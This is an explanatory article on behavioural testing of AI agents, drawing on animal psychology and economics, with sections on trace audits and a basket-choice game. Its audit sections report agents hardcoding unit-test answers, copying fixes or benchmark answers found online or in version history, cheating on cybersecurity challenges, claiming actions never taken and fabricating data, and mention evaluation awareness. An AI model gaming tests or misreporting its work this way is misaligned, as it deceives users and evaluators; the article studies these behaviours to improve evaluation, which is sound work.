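# Behavioural testing of AI agents: inferring strategies from actions and isolating differences with controlled environments

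## What behavioural testing borrows from psychology, economics and the study of animals

In behavioural testing, a researcher records an AI agent's actions, changes something in its surroundings, records the actions again, and works out which rule best explains both records. Psychologists and zoologists have long studied people and animals in this way. Evaluators of AI agents usually just set a task and score the result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, object that such a score leaves out how the agent reached the result, which is often the best guide to what it will do when circumstances change.

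### The basic terms, with a shopping agent as example

Suppose a user asks a piece of software to buy wireless headphones for under 80 dollars that are comfortable enough for a long flight. The software opens a web shop, runs a search, reads a few product pages and puts one pair in the cart. It is an agent, which is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to complete a task. This one uses a language model, which only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into clicks and searches, returns the resulting page to the model, keeps notes, holds the standing instructions and ends the run after, say, forty actions.

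At every step the agent has a history *h*, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and a set of possible next actions *a*. Its policy, π(*a* | *h*), gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Nobody can write out the policy of a language-model agent, because the number of possible histories has no practical limit. Researchers therefore look for a strategy, a compact rule that describes the policy well enough to predict the agent's choices, for example "Open the three best-rated pairs under 80 dollars and take the cheapest". The rule is the researcher's description, and the agent may contain nothing that resembles it.

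A trace is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and messages from one run. The AI company Anthropic, in its engineering guidance on evaluations, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms and keeps all of them apart from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with a message that it has booked the flight, while the airline's database holds no reservation. (Anthropic's "evaluation harness" is the software that runs the tests, which is a different thing from the harness around the model.)

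A success metric is a score that an evaluator computes from the outcome. For the shopping agent, it could be 1 if the user buys the recommended pair and 0 otherwise. Cherep and colleagues imagine two agents. Agent A recommends whatever has high ratings, while agent B works out what the user values and recommends a pair to match. Both can lead to purchases, since no user can check every alternative in the shop. A behavioural test is a measurement on traces that can tell such agents apart even when their scores are the same. It requires observation, perturbation and interpretation.

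### Observation

Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, set out four questions for observers to ask in 1963. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapted them to machines. For the shopping agent, they are roughly as follows.

| Question | For an animal | For the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers the behaviour, and what produces it? | Which features of a product page set off a purchase, and through which computation? |
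| Development | How did this individual acquire it? | Which training data, rewards or later updates led to it? |
| Function | How does it help the animal survive and reproduce? | Whom does it serve, so that developers keep it or copy it? |
| Evolution | From which ancestral traits did it arise? | Which earlier models, datasets and design habits does it come from? |

A behaviour can have several correct explanations that answer different questions. A bird sings its song because it learned it and also because of its species' history, and a full account includes both. Similarly, an agent may favour highly rated headphones because the star ratings are at the top of the page and also because its training rewarded such picks. Testing a finished agent mostly addresses one half of the mechanism question, the outside triggers. A researcher has to look inside the model to study the other half, the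 inner computation, and usually needs the developer's records to study how the behaviour developed.

Reading a handful of traces is the obvious way to begin. Cherep and colleagues consider it good practice but unreliable, because readers tend to find what they already suspect. Engineering teams have started to analyse larger numbers of traces. A guide from OpenAI describes a procedure in which a team collects many traced runs, scores each one, summarises each trace in a short document, looks for patterns that recur across the set, and follows one important pattern back to the part of the system that a person should inspect. This procedure finds recurring patterns but does not establish their causes.

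### Perturbation

A trace often fits several rules. If the headphones in the cart were both the best rated and the first in the list, a rule about ratings and a rule about position explain the purchase equally well. Observing more purchases in a shop that sorts by rating won't show which rule the agent follows. The researcher can test this with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one feature of the environment and holding the rest fixed, for instance by moving the best-rated pair to the bottom of the page.

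The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan ran a similar test on a fox terrier called Tony. *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) describes how Morgan threw a ball into a right-angled corner, always so that it struck the left side. At first Tony chased the ball closely, but by the fourth day he reliably took a short cut to the place where it would arrive after the bounce. On the fifth day Morgan threw the ball against the right side. Tony ran the old short cut to the left and searched for eleven minutes, and three more throws ended similarly. Tony had learned where to run, but from the first four days alone, an observer could not have told this apart from an ability to predict the rebound.

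Behavioural testing borrows from economics the practice of changing how choices are presented. Classical theory described a buyer who maximises expected utility, the sum of the values of all possible results, each weighted by its probability. Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that real decision-makers have limited knowledge and ability to calculate, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later showed that people's mental shortcuts lead to consistent errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein built on this work with the nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing any option.

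Classical theory predicts that a nudge, such as reordering a list or preselecting an option, will not change the choice of a buyer who cares only about price, comfort and battery life and already knows all three for every pair. A tester can therefore use nudges to measure how much presentation affects choices. Earlier experiments that Cherep and colleagues cite found that language-model agents are hypersensitive to nudges.

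Rahwan and colleagues distinguish a within-machine approach, which follows one machine through different conditions, from a between-machine approach, which compares several machines in the same condition. A researcher can use a within-machine comparison to learn what a single agent responds to, for example by moving the best-rated headphones down the page. Testing whether another agent responds less requires a between-machine comparison, and the result means little unless both agents saw the same pages.

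### Interpretation

Inferring a rule from a record of actions is harder than it looks. Late in the nineteenth century, George Romanes studied animal minds by imagining what he would do in the animal's situation. Morgan replied that a researcher may not explain an animal's activity by higher psychological processes if processes lower in the scale of psychological evolution can fairly explain it. Psychologists now call this principle Morgan's canon.

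A lucky accident followed by habit was enough to explain how Tony, the dog, came to open a gate, though the finished trick looked planned. He would put his head under the latch, lift it and wait for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched the habit form. At first, Tony pushed his head out between the railings in different places to look at the road, and once it happened to come up under the latch. It then took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before he went straight to the right gap.

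Morgan's canon can be interpreted in several ways. Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", but many readers take the canon as a preference for simple explanations. The article on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that an explanation with the fewest mental processes may require more evolutionary changes than its rival, so two standards of simplicity can favour different explanations of the same chimpanzee's behaviour. Others read the canon as a safeguard against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in other creatures. Some philosophers would drop it as an obstacle to research.

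Morgan's canon is also hard to apply to AI agents because he defended it on evolutionary grounds. An animal may stand at a stage where a higher faculty has not yet evolved, so the presence of that faculty needs proof. A language model has no place on that scale, and it is far from obvious which of its processes should count as lower. Testers can still use the canon to decide which explanation to test first. If the shopping agent picks headphones that suit the user, the researcher first tests the simple explanation, that it buys whatever tops the list, by arranging a page on which the top item suits the user badly. The researcher accepts a richer explanation only if the simple one fails to predict the agent's choice. Testers should also keep Morgan's exception that the canon does not rule out a higher process as an explanation when independent evidence already shows that the animal has it.

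The canon protects against crediting a subject with too much. The primatologist Frans de Waal warned of the opposite mistake, and gave examples in an interview with Steve Mirsky for *Different Minds* (2016). Researchers had rated gibbons as less intelligent than other primates because they did nothing when a task required them to pick up a string attached to food. Gibbons' hands are made for hanging from branches, and when Ben Beck placed the strings where gibbons could grab them, they did as well as the other species. Elephants refuse to reach for food with a stick held in the trunk, apparently because they also need the trunk to smell the food, but they will move a box under food that hangs too high.

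An agent's harness can make it fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities, as the badly placed string did. A shopping agent that never uses customer reviews may give them no weight, or the harness may cut off each page before the reviews begin. The traces look the same in both cases until the tester raises the limit on page length. Voudouris (2025) argues in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests designed for people can lead researchers to overrate or underrate AI systems, and recommends the methods of animal research because that field has struggled with both errors for decades. Following Morgan, a tester checks a success by finding a situation in which a cruder rule would fail, and following de Waal, checks a failure by posing the same problem in another way.

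### How agents differ from animals and people as subjects

Each trial changes an animal. Morgan could not return Tony to the state before the first throw against the left side, so his results depended partly on the order of the trials. A researcher who controls an agent's software can save the shop, the cart and the agent's memory at step 12, then run a hundred copies from that point with one feature changed in half of them. Many runs are needed because most language-model agents choose partly at random, so the same start can lead to different purchases even when nothing is changed. Rahwan and colleagues also note that scientists can dissect and modify AI systems more easily and thoroughly than many living ones.

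Agents are easy to copy, so researchers can mistake repeated runs for separate subjects. A thousand runs of one agent are a thousand measurements of a single subject. They can give precise estimates of its choice probabilities without showing how agents in general behave, or even how the same language model behaves in another harness. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists training history, deployment context, interface design, safety tuning, tool access, memory and system instructions as factors that may substantially alter an agent's apparent psychological profile. For this reason, Cherep and colleagues study the agent in its environment rather than the model alone. Resetting a commercial agent also may not restore the same subject, because the provider can update it between experiments.

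Unlike laboratory animals, agents are fluent in human language. Morgan thought language was a great advantage in studying people, because they can tell each other about their experience, but he argued that this advantage depends on the speaker and listener being alike. Agents can explain themselves, apologise and describe their own limits, but *Machine Psychometrics* stresses that they differ fundamentally from living things in memory, training and embodiment. A tester therefore cannot simply take an agent's account of why it chose a pair of headphones as a report of its reasons, and has to explain the account as another piece of behaviour.

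Language models are also trained on the published literature on psychological tests. A model may therefore give the textbook answer to a famous experiment from memory, and under Morgan's canon researchers should rule out this explanation first. *CheeseBench* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Each of its environments follows a specific published rodent experiment, but the language model receives only a numerical reward as feedback and no task-specific instructions. The model therefore can't identify the experiment from the wording of instructions, though it could in principle still recognise the experiment's structure. An agent may also recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

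### Origins of the research programme

The call for a separate science of AI behaviour dates from April 2019, when 23 researchers from computer science, economics, biology and other fields published *Machine behaviour* in *Nature*. Rahwan and colleagues used "AI agent" for anything from a news-ranking algorithm to a driverless car. They argued that companies often keep their code secret, and that even open code may not be enough to predict what a system will do. Most of the people studying these systems were the engineers who had made them, and few of those engineers had formal training in experimental method.

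Language-model agents came later. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues gather findings on how these agents behave alone, in groups and with people. They credit the 2019 article but say the early work mostly set out a research programme. Their approach is to observe behaviour, design interventions to test hypotheses, and use theory to interpret the results. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it, and they attribute behaviour to the model together with its memory, tools and setting.

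Cherep and colleagues presented their version at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, and the full paper followed at the machine-learning conference ICML in Seoul in 2026. They call for methods that recover strategies from sequences of actions, environments that isolate differences in behaviour, and studies of agents that interact with each other. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and two of its three case studies are the same group's earlier work. The parallel with animals and people is therefore a reason to try these methods on agents but, so far, only modest evidence that they succeed. The argument starts from equifinality, behavioural scientists' term for different processes arriving at the same outcome.

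## What a success score cannot tell apart

A negotiator can win the same discount for a client by finding out what the other side values or by making threats. Cherep and colleagues use this example to introduce equifinality, where different methods lead to the same outcome. The two methods will have different consequences at the next meeting, but an observer who sees only the discount can't tell which one the negotiator used.

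### When a score fails to identify a property

Cherep and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. Let *M* be the success metric, which gives every policy π a score, and let φ be a property that the tester cares about, such as robustness or the agent's strategy. *M* fails to identify φ if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

*M*(π₁) = *M*(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂).

A single such pair is enough. More runs will measure the score more precisely, but even a perfectly known score leaves φ open. A behavioural test adds a function *B*, which the tester computes from traces and chooses so that

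φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ *B*(π₁) ≠ *B*(π₂).

Agents that differ in the property φ must therefore differ in the measurement *B*. The reverse need not hold, since two agents with the same strategy can differ in *B* merely because one writes longer notes. A *B* that returned every trace in full would easily meet the condition, because it would separate almost any two agents, but it would explain nothing about them. It is harder to find a *B* that is short enough to read and varies with φ and little else.

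*B* is also limited to what happened in the runs. If two agents would behave differently only in situations that never came up, the tester has to change the environment to tell them apart, as with the reordered shop page.

Whether *M* identifies φ also depends on which policies are realistic. An exam with the answer key taped under the desk still measures knowledge as long as no candidate looks there. Similarly, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, can stop measuring what it was meant to measure once agents find shortcuts that earlier agents missed, even if its tasks stay the same.

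### Two repairs that pass the same ten tests

In one of Cherep and colleagues' scenarios, an agent has to fix a bug, and the success metric is whether the code passes all its unit tests, which are automatic checks that compare a function's output with the right answer. One agent hardcodes the answers to the failing tests, while another fixes the general fault. An example with invented code and numbers shows the difference.

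Suppose a function that should identify leap years counts every year divisible by four. It passes eight of the developer's ten unit tests but fails the ones for 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Agent 1 adds two lines that return "no" for 1900 and 2100. Agent 2 replaces the faulty line with the full rule. Both agents' code passes all ten tests.

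The tester then tries twenty years that neither agent has seen: twelve ordinary years and the century years 1600, 1700, 1800, 2200, 2300, 2400, 2500 and 2800. Agent 1's code gives the wrong answer for 1700, 1800, 2200, 2300 and 2500.

| Measure (invented example) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests passed, out of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Held-out years correct, out of 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Lines added or removed | 2 | 2 |
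| Test values copied into the code | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows measure the edit itself. Cherep and colleagues suggest looking at an edit's size, the complexity of its control structure and its level of abstraction. Size doesn't distinguish the agents here, because both edits are two lines long. The number of copied test values does, but it could mislead a tester elsewhere. For example, a correct program for public holidays may need a list of specific dates.

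Testing on held-out years is still outcome testing, so catching this bug does not require a new kind of test. A few more unit tests would have caught agent 1, and Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the hardcoding is visible in the finished code. But they argue that adding metrics does not solve the general problem, because different strategies can produce the same list of scores, just as they can produce the same single score. Somebody also has to discover a property before anyone can write a metric for it.

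Extra tests don't help when different processes produce the same result. Suppose agent 3 finds the developer's later fix in the project's version history and copies it. Its code is identical to agent 2's, so no test of the code can distinguish the two agents. The command that opened the history appears only in the trace.

### Earlier cases from robot control

Researchers in robot control had already run into this problem with agents that use no language model. They often train a controller by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible, and compare controllers by return, the total reward collected. Cherep and colleagues describe three cases.

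In 2021 Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to the extremes of its range, full on or full off. It matched the return of conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, but such control can damage a physical robot. In 2023 Raffin and colleagues compared learned walking controllers with simple oscillators, which move the legs in a fixed rhythm without reading any sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. The learned controllers got much worse when the sensors were noisy or when they were moved from simulation to a real robot, while the oscillators kept working. In 2024 Voelcker and colleagues found that switching between two seemingly equivalent versions of a task could change the scores and ranking of standard learning algorithms, and that the same algorithm could behave quite differently in each.

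Cherep and colleagues treat evaluation as separate from the claim, held by some researchers, that a well-designed reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, because that claim is about learning. A reward may induce good behaviour in training without showing how the agent produces it or whether it will last in other conditions. A designer might argue that a penalty for violent motor commands would have ruled out the on-off controller, but in a simulator with perfect sensors, a walker that depends on its sensors and one that ignores them can earn the same reward. Somebody has to disturb the sensors to tell them apart, and the designer can then add the disturbance to the training.

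### What auditors found in successful runs

Since 2025, several groups have reviewed the traces of agents that passed their tasks. Language models do most of the reading because a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments these models process.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. A language model checked 1,634 of the traces against written rubrics, and the researchers examined a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's own answer online. Other agents hardcoded plausible results to pass unit tests, much as agent 1 did, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. One harness contained examples from the benchmark, so the team discarded its results. The sample included failed runs, so it doesn't show how often these behaviours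 occurred in successful ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs with a similar tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported. CAISI found that some agents had looked up walkthroughs of cybersecurity challenges. CAISI's British counterpart tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them used shortcuts or forbidden actions in such challenges, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

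#### Customer service

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did calculate a rate. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written rulebook. The researchers counted a success only if it also passed six yes-or-no checks. The agent had to

- follow the rulebook in its actions
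- describe the rules correctly
- do what it claimed to have done
- report data accurately
- respect the customer's stated wishes
- answer the customer's questions, or explain why it did not.

Each agent attempted every task four times.

| Model | Retail, reported success | Retail, with checks | Airline, reported success | Airline, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
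| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on reported success but lower on the stricter count. The models also made different errors. Mistral-Large-3 often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, while GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had agreed to but never did.

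GPT-5 was also the judge, including of its own runs. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but they did not measure how many violations it missed. The checks cover only what an agent does and writes, so they miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct action, which is one reason to study an agent's internals.

A bigger difficulty is that an all-or-nothing rule gives a misquoted fee the same weight as an unauthorised refund. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows why this matters. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check traces against them. In 424 runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it found violations that the benchmark's own score misses, some of them trivial. In one run with a perfect score, a customer asked the agent to find clashes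 among seven reservations and cancel the duplicates, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex marked the agent down for not checking afterwards that the cancellations had gone through, which could have harmed the customer. It also marked the agent down for sending the customer text in the same message as a database command and for remarking that the itinerary now made more sense, neither of which could have done any harm.

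A graded scale deals with part of this problem. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 1,300 runs on very long programming tasks and used a language model to help give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first step towards an exploit, and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass of the grader in the submitted work.

Benchmarks sometimes mark an agent wrong when it is right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Once they excluded these, the average share of tasks that agents could be expected to solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An auditor that reads traces to find faulty tasks might blame the task whenever the agent failed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tested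 for this bias. On most of the benchmarks compared, the auditor that read traces flagged at least as large a share of the tasks the agent had passed as an auditor that saw no traces.

Kirgis and colleagues also provide a real pair of agents with roughly equal *M* and different φ. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same success score, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a violation about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few to put much trust in the exact ratio.

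#### Programming

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looked for weak working methods, whether or not they broke a rule. It compared each of 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with other successful runs on the same task. A run scored well if it covered similar steps and moved in a sensible order from exploring the code to changing it and testing it. The researchers classed 122 runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". In 42 of these, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked, and in 41 it made a partial repair that the tests were too weak to catch. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

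This method can penalise original solutions because it treats the usual routes to success as the standard. The researchers classified 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid alternative solutions.

Agent 3, which copied the later fix, has many real counterparts. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They called a pass unearned if it did not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They called it a violation only if the trace also showed that the agent knowingly chose to use a specific trick and that the trick affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. (Other testers avoid judging intent by setting tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.) One language model judged each run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. Two of the researchers separately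 labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31. This is encouraging, but it excludes the eight runs that people found hardest to classify.

On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 committed violations on 24% of 49 tasks, and the later Claude Fable 5 did so on 73% of the same tasks. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 104 tasks. Many of the violations involved reference solutions that agents found in the version history. The older and newer models attempted the same tasks, so the increase reflects a change in the models' behaviour.

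The next models reversed the trend, with 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This reversal is harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues did not control for differences in access to the version history and the internet. The newer agents may have behaved better, or they may have had fewer opportunities.

### When an outcome score is enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in use. They are answering what they call the "a win is a win" principle, the view that a developer with a broken program may not care where the fix came from. An agent hired to fix a new bug has no later fix to copy.

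In one of Luo and colleagues' engineering tasks, an agent had to build a machine-readable description of an industrial robot, and three models passed by downloading an existing one. The researchers then blocked internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Claude Fable 5 succeeded once, and the other eight attempts failed. The block also stopped the agents from installing ordinary software libraries, which may explain some of the drop.

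Cherep and colleagues add that the objection mixes the moral question of whether good ends excuse bad means with the factual question of what results to expect once conditions change. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to look at the process.

Competitive benchmarks are still appropriate where the score identifies the property of interest, as it often does in software. Anthropic considers automatic tests a natural fit for coding agents and a review of the trace a useful addition. Strict rules about procedure can also do harm. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

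Anthropic describes a τ²-bench booking task in which even the outcome check was too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules and failed the task as written, although its solution was better for the customer. The airline might well have called the solution a violation, so an auditor has to decide whose standard applies before counting successes and failures.

Some differences in process matter only to some users. *FML-bench* (2026) compares agents that carry out machine-learning research. Of its top three agents, Autoresearch made its first improvement fastest and explored only moderately far from its starting point. TAS v2 was the slowest to improve, explored the furthest and ranked first. A laboratory that can run the full search may choose between them by final score, but one that has to stop early must also consider how quickly each agent improves.

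The purpose of the test can also determine whether a success score is enough, even when the result is certainly correct. Suppose an agent returns the two prime factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. A user who needed those factors has no reason to ask whether the agent calculated them or found them in a published table, but a user who wants to know whether it can factor the next number has to read the trace.

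## Watching how an agent gathers information before it chooses

A trace shows which pages a shopping agent opened, but not which facts on those pages affected its purchase. One product page may hold the price, the weight, the battery life and forty reviews. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people, who can take in a page at a glance. They address it with process tracing, which studies a decision through the search for information that comes before it. In the usual experiment, the researcher hides each relevant fact behind its own cover, charges the participant for each look, and treats the sequence of looks as data.

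Mouselab, which John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson introduced in 1988, was one of the first computer versions of this method. As *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* describes it, participants choose between gambles whose payoffs are hidden in a table, and click a cell to reveal its value. The order of the clicks can distinguish decision rules that lead to the same choice. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* compares two such rules using the example of buying headphones. A buyer who follows "take the best" compares all the headphones on the most important feature and stops as soon as one pair is ahead. A buyer who weighs and adds up every feature usually examines one pair fully before moving to the next, and uses nearly all the available information.

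The covers may also change how people search, because working the mouse takes effort. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* repeats this objection and uses eye tracking instead. Eye tracking can't be used on a language model. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses the number of reasoning tokens a model produces as a stand-in for reaction time, but this measures how much effort a picture takes, not which parts of it the model used.

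### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave language models a game that the psychologists Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths had designed for people. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. Each type of prize is worth a known number of points, and these values always add up to 30. Each cell holds the number of prizes of that type in that basket and is hidden at first. The numbers range from 0 to 10, average 5 and usually lie between 3 and 7.

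Opening a cell costs 2 points in most versions. The player opens as many as it likes and then chooses one basket *i*, which pays the weighted sum

*r* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the value of prize *j* and *B*ᵢⱼ is the number of those prizes in the basket. In an example from the instructions, prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. A basket with five A's and four B's pays 143 points, and a player who opened three cells to find it keeps 137.

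People used a mouse to play. The models received the table as text, with question marks for hidden cells, and could call one function to open a cell and another to choose a basket. In a table with five baskets and five prizes where every cell was hidden, opening all the cells used 50 points.

### When another look is worth its price

A small invented game shows the arithmetic. Suppose that every hidden cell holds 3, 5 or 7, each with a probability of one third.

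| Prize | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 27 points | ? | ? |
| B: 3 points | ? | ? |

Before the player looks at any prize, each basket is worth 5 × 27 + 5 × 3 = 150 points on average. The player opens prize A in basket 1. If it shows 7, the basket's expected value rises to 204 and the player takes it. If it shows 3, the value falls to 96 and the player does better with basket 2, which is still worth 150. If it shows 5, both baskets are worth 150. The chosen basket is worth 168 on average over the three cases, so the look gains 18 points, and the game deducts 2 for it. Opening prize B first would gain only 2 points on average, which equals the deduction. In this game, a first look at a prize worth *p* points always gains 2*p*/3 on average.

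Whether the player should also open prize A in basket 2 depends on the number in basket 1. After a 7, looking gains nothing because basket 2 can at best tie. After a 3, the player should take basket 2 without looking, because no number in that cell would make basket 1 the better choice. Looking is worthwhile only after a 5, when it again gains 18 points.

This player maximises earnings net of the cost of looking. Herbert Simon described a different habit, satisficing, in which a person searches until something meets a set standard. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment once one is good enough. In the small game, a satisficer might accept the first basket it finds with at least five A's. It would then stop after a 5, even though another look would raise its expected net earnings, and look again after a 3, even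 though doing so would not raise them.

| Rule (invented example) | Average looks | Average value of chosen basket | Average net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | 0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Take the first basket with at least five A's | 1.33 | 168.0 | 165.3 |
| Look only if the expected gain exceeds the price | 1.33 | 174.0 | 171.3 |
| Open all four cells | 4 | 174.9 | 166.9 |

The satisficer earns almost as much as the player who opens every cell, but searches very differently. It also opens the same number of cells as the price-conscious player, one in two thirds of games and two in the rest, so to tell those two apart a tester has to check what the first cell held before each of them stopped or went on. Changing the price to 20 points a look would also separate them, because the price-conscious player would choose at once while a satisficer with a fixed standard would search as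 before.

### The resource-rational model and the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis extends this calculation from opening cells to thinking in general, and assumes that people make the best use of limited mental resources. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) models a decision maker who holds beliefs about the options and can refine them through a series of computations, each with a cost. The decision maker eventually stops and takes the option that looks best. The ideal policy maximises the expected value of that option minus the total cost of the computations.

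Finding the ideal policy takes a great deal of computing, so the researchers used a shortcut, the meta-greedy policy, which evaluates each computation as if the decision had to follow immediately. For a computation *c*, the net gain is

E[value of the best option after *c*] − value of the best option now − cost of *c*.

The policy carries out the computation with the largest net gain and stops when no computation has a positive net gain. This is the price-conscious rule from the small game. Earlier work that Callaway and colleagues cite found that this rule explains people's Mouselab clicks nearly as well as the ideal policy. In their own experiment, 150 people averaged 90 points a game when the model was used to select which looks to discount, and 82 when the discounts were random.

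In the model, every mental operation must have a cost on the same scale as the reward. In Mouselab the experimenter sets that cost by charging for clicks. Elsewhere a researcher has to infer it from behaviour, and a researcher who can assume any cost can make a very long or very short search look sensible. Choosing what to assume about the information a look reveals gives the researcher similar freedom. In *Feasible Search Behavior*, Sato and Shirakawa (2026) work out every search pattern compatible with at least one such assumption. The basket game avoids much of this problem because the instructions state the price and describe what the cells hold. Callaway and colleagues concede that people may not trade off costs and benefits as well as the model assumes.

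A person who plays the basket game has to multiply and add, but the score doesn't include that effort. A language model's reasoning instead uses tokens, which the user pays for, but these don't reduce the score either.

### How the models searched

The eight models in the 2025 experiment date from around 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. In control games, which contained no nudge, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without opening any cells. GPT-4o Mini opened many cells, often in multiples of five, which suggests that it was uncovering whole rows or columns. People averaged 161 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo about 147 and GPT-4o Mini 143, compared with 150 for random play and about 184 for optimal play. The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and random play is within the margin of error, as expected for a player that rarely opens cells. GPT-4o Mini spent more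 points opening cells than it gained from the information, and would have scored higher by choosing a basket without opening any.

Cherep and colleagues compared the models' searches with people's by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of games in which a player opened at most *x* cells. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any *x*:

*D* = maxₓ | *F*agent(*x*) − *F*human(*x*) |.

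If people stopped within four looks in 80% of games and an agent did so in 10%, the gap at four would be 0.70. *D* is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It measures the size of a difference but not its direction. In the control games, the GPT models had distances between 0.71 and 0.76, although GPT-3.5 Turbo bought too little and GPT-4o Mini too much. *D* also doesn't reflect which cells a player opened, or in what order. Maps of the opened cells showed that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the columns on the left, while people spread their looks evenly.

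Some models played more like people when the prompt included twelve examples of human games. The distance from human play fell to between 0.16 and 0.34 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini. In the enlarged study, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) repeatedly split the human players in half and compared the halves to show how much two groups of people differ by chance.

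### Four identical scores

In half of the games in one experiment, the player could accept a recommended basket before opening any cells. This default was the basket with the most prizes in total, whatever the prizes were worth.

| Player | Points in control games | Points with a default | Chose the default when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 161 | 174.92 | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143 | 179.54 | 100% |
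| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 179.54 | 100% |
| o3-mini | 159 | 179.54 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 163 | 179.54 | 100% |

The four models' scores agree to the second decimal place, and their acceptance rates explain why. All the models played matched games, so any that accepted every default without opening a cell would earn the same score. Opening cells first would have reduced a model's score, even if it then chose the same basket. The identical scores therefore suggest that the models accepted the defaults immediately. With a default available, the models didn't need to search, and the 20-point gap between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o disappeared.

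Accepting the default was reasonable, since the four models earned more than people did and came within about four points of optimal play. The score doesn't show whether a model would also accept a bad recommendation. In another experiment, the game suggested a basket at random, either before or after the player's choice, and showed one of that basket's high cells for free. People took the early suggestions 35% of the time and many of the models took them significantly more often, although most models earned less than people in these games. The free cell gave players some reason to consider the basket, so they should sometimes have accepted it, but a random suggestion deserves less trust than a default chosen by a sensible rule.

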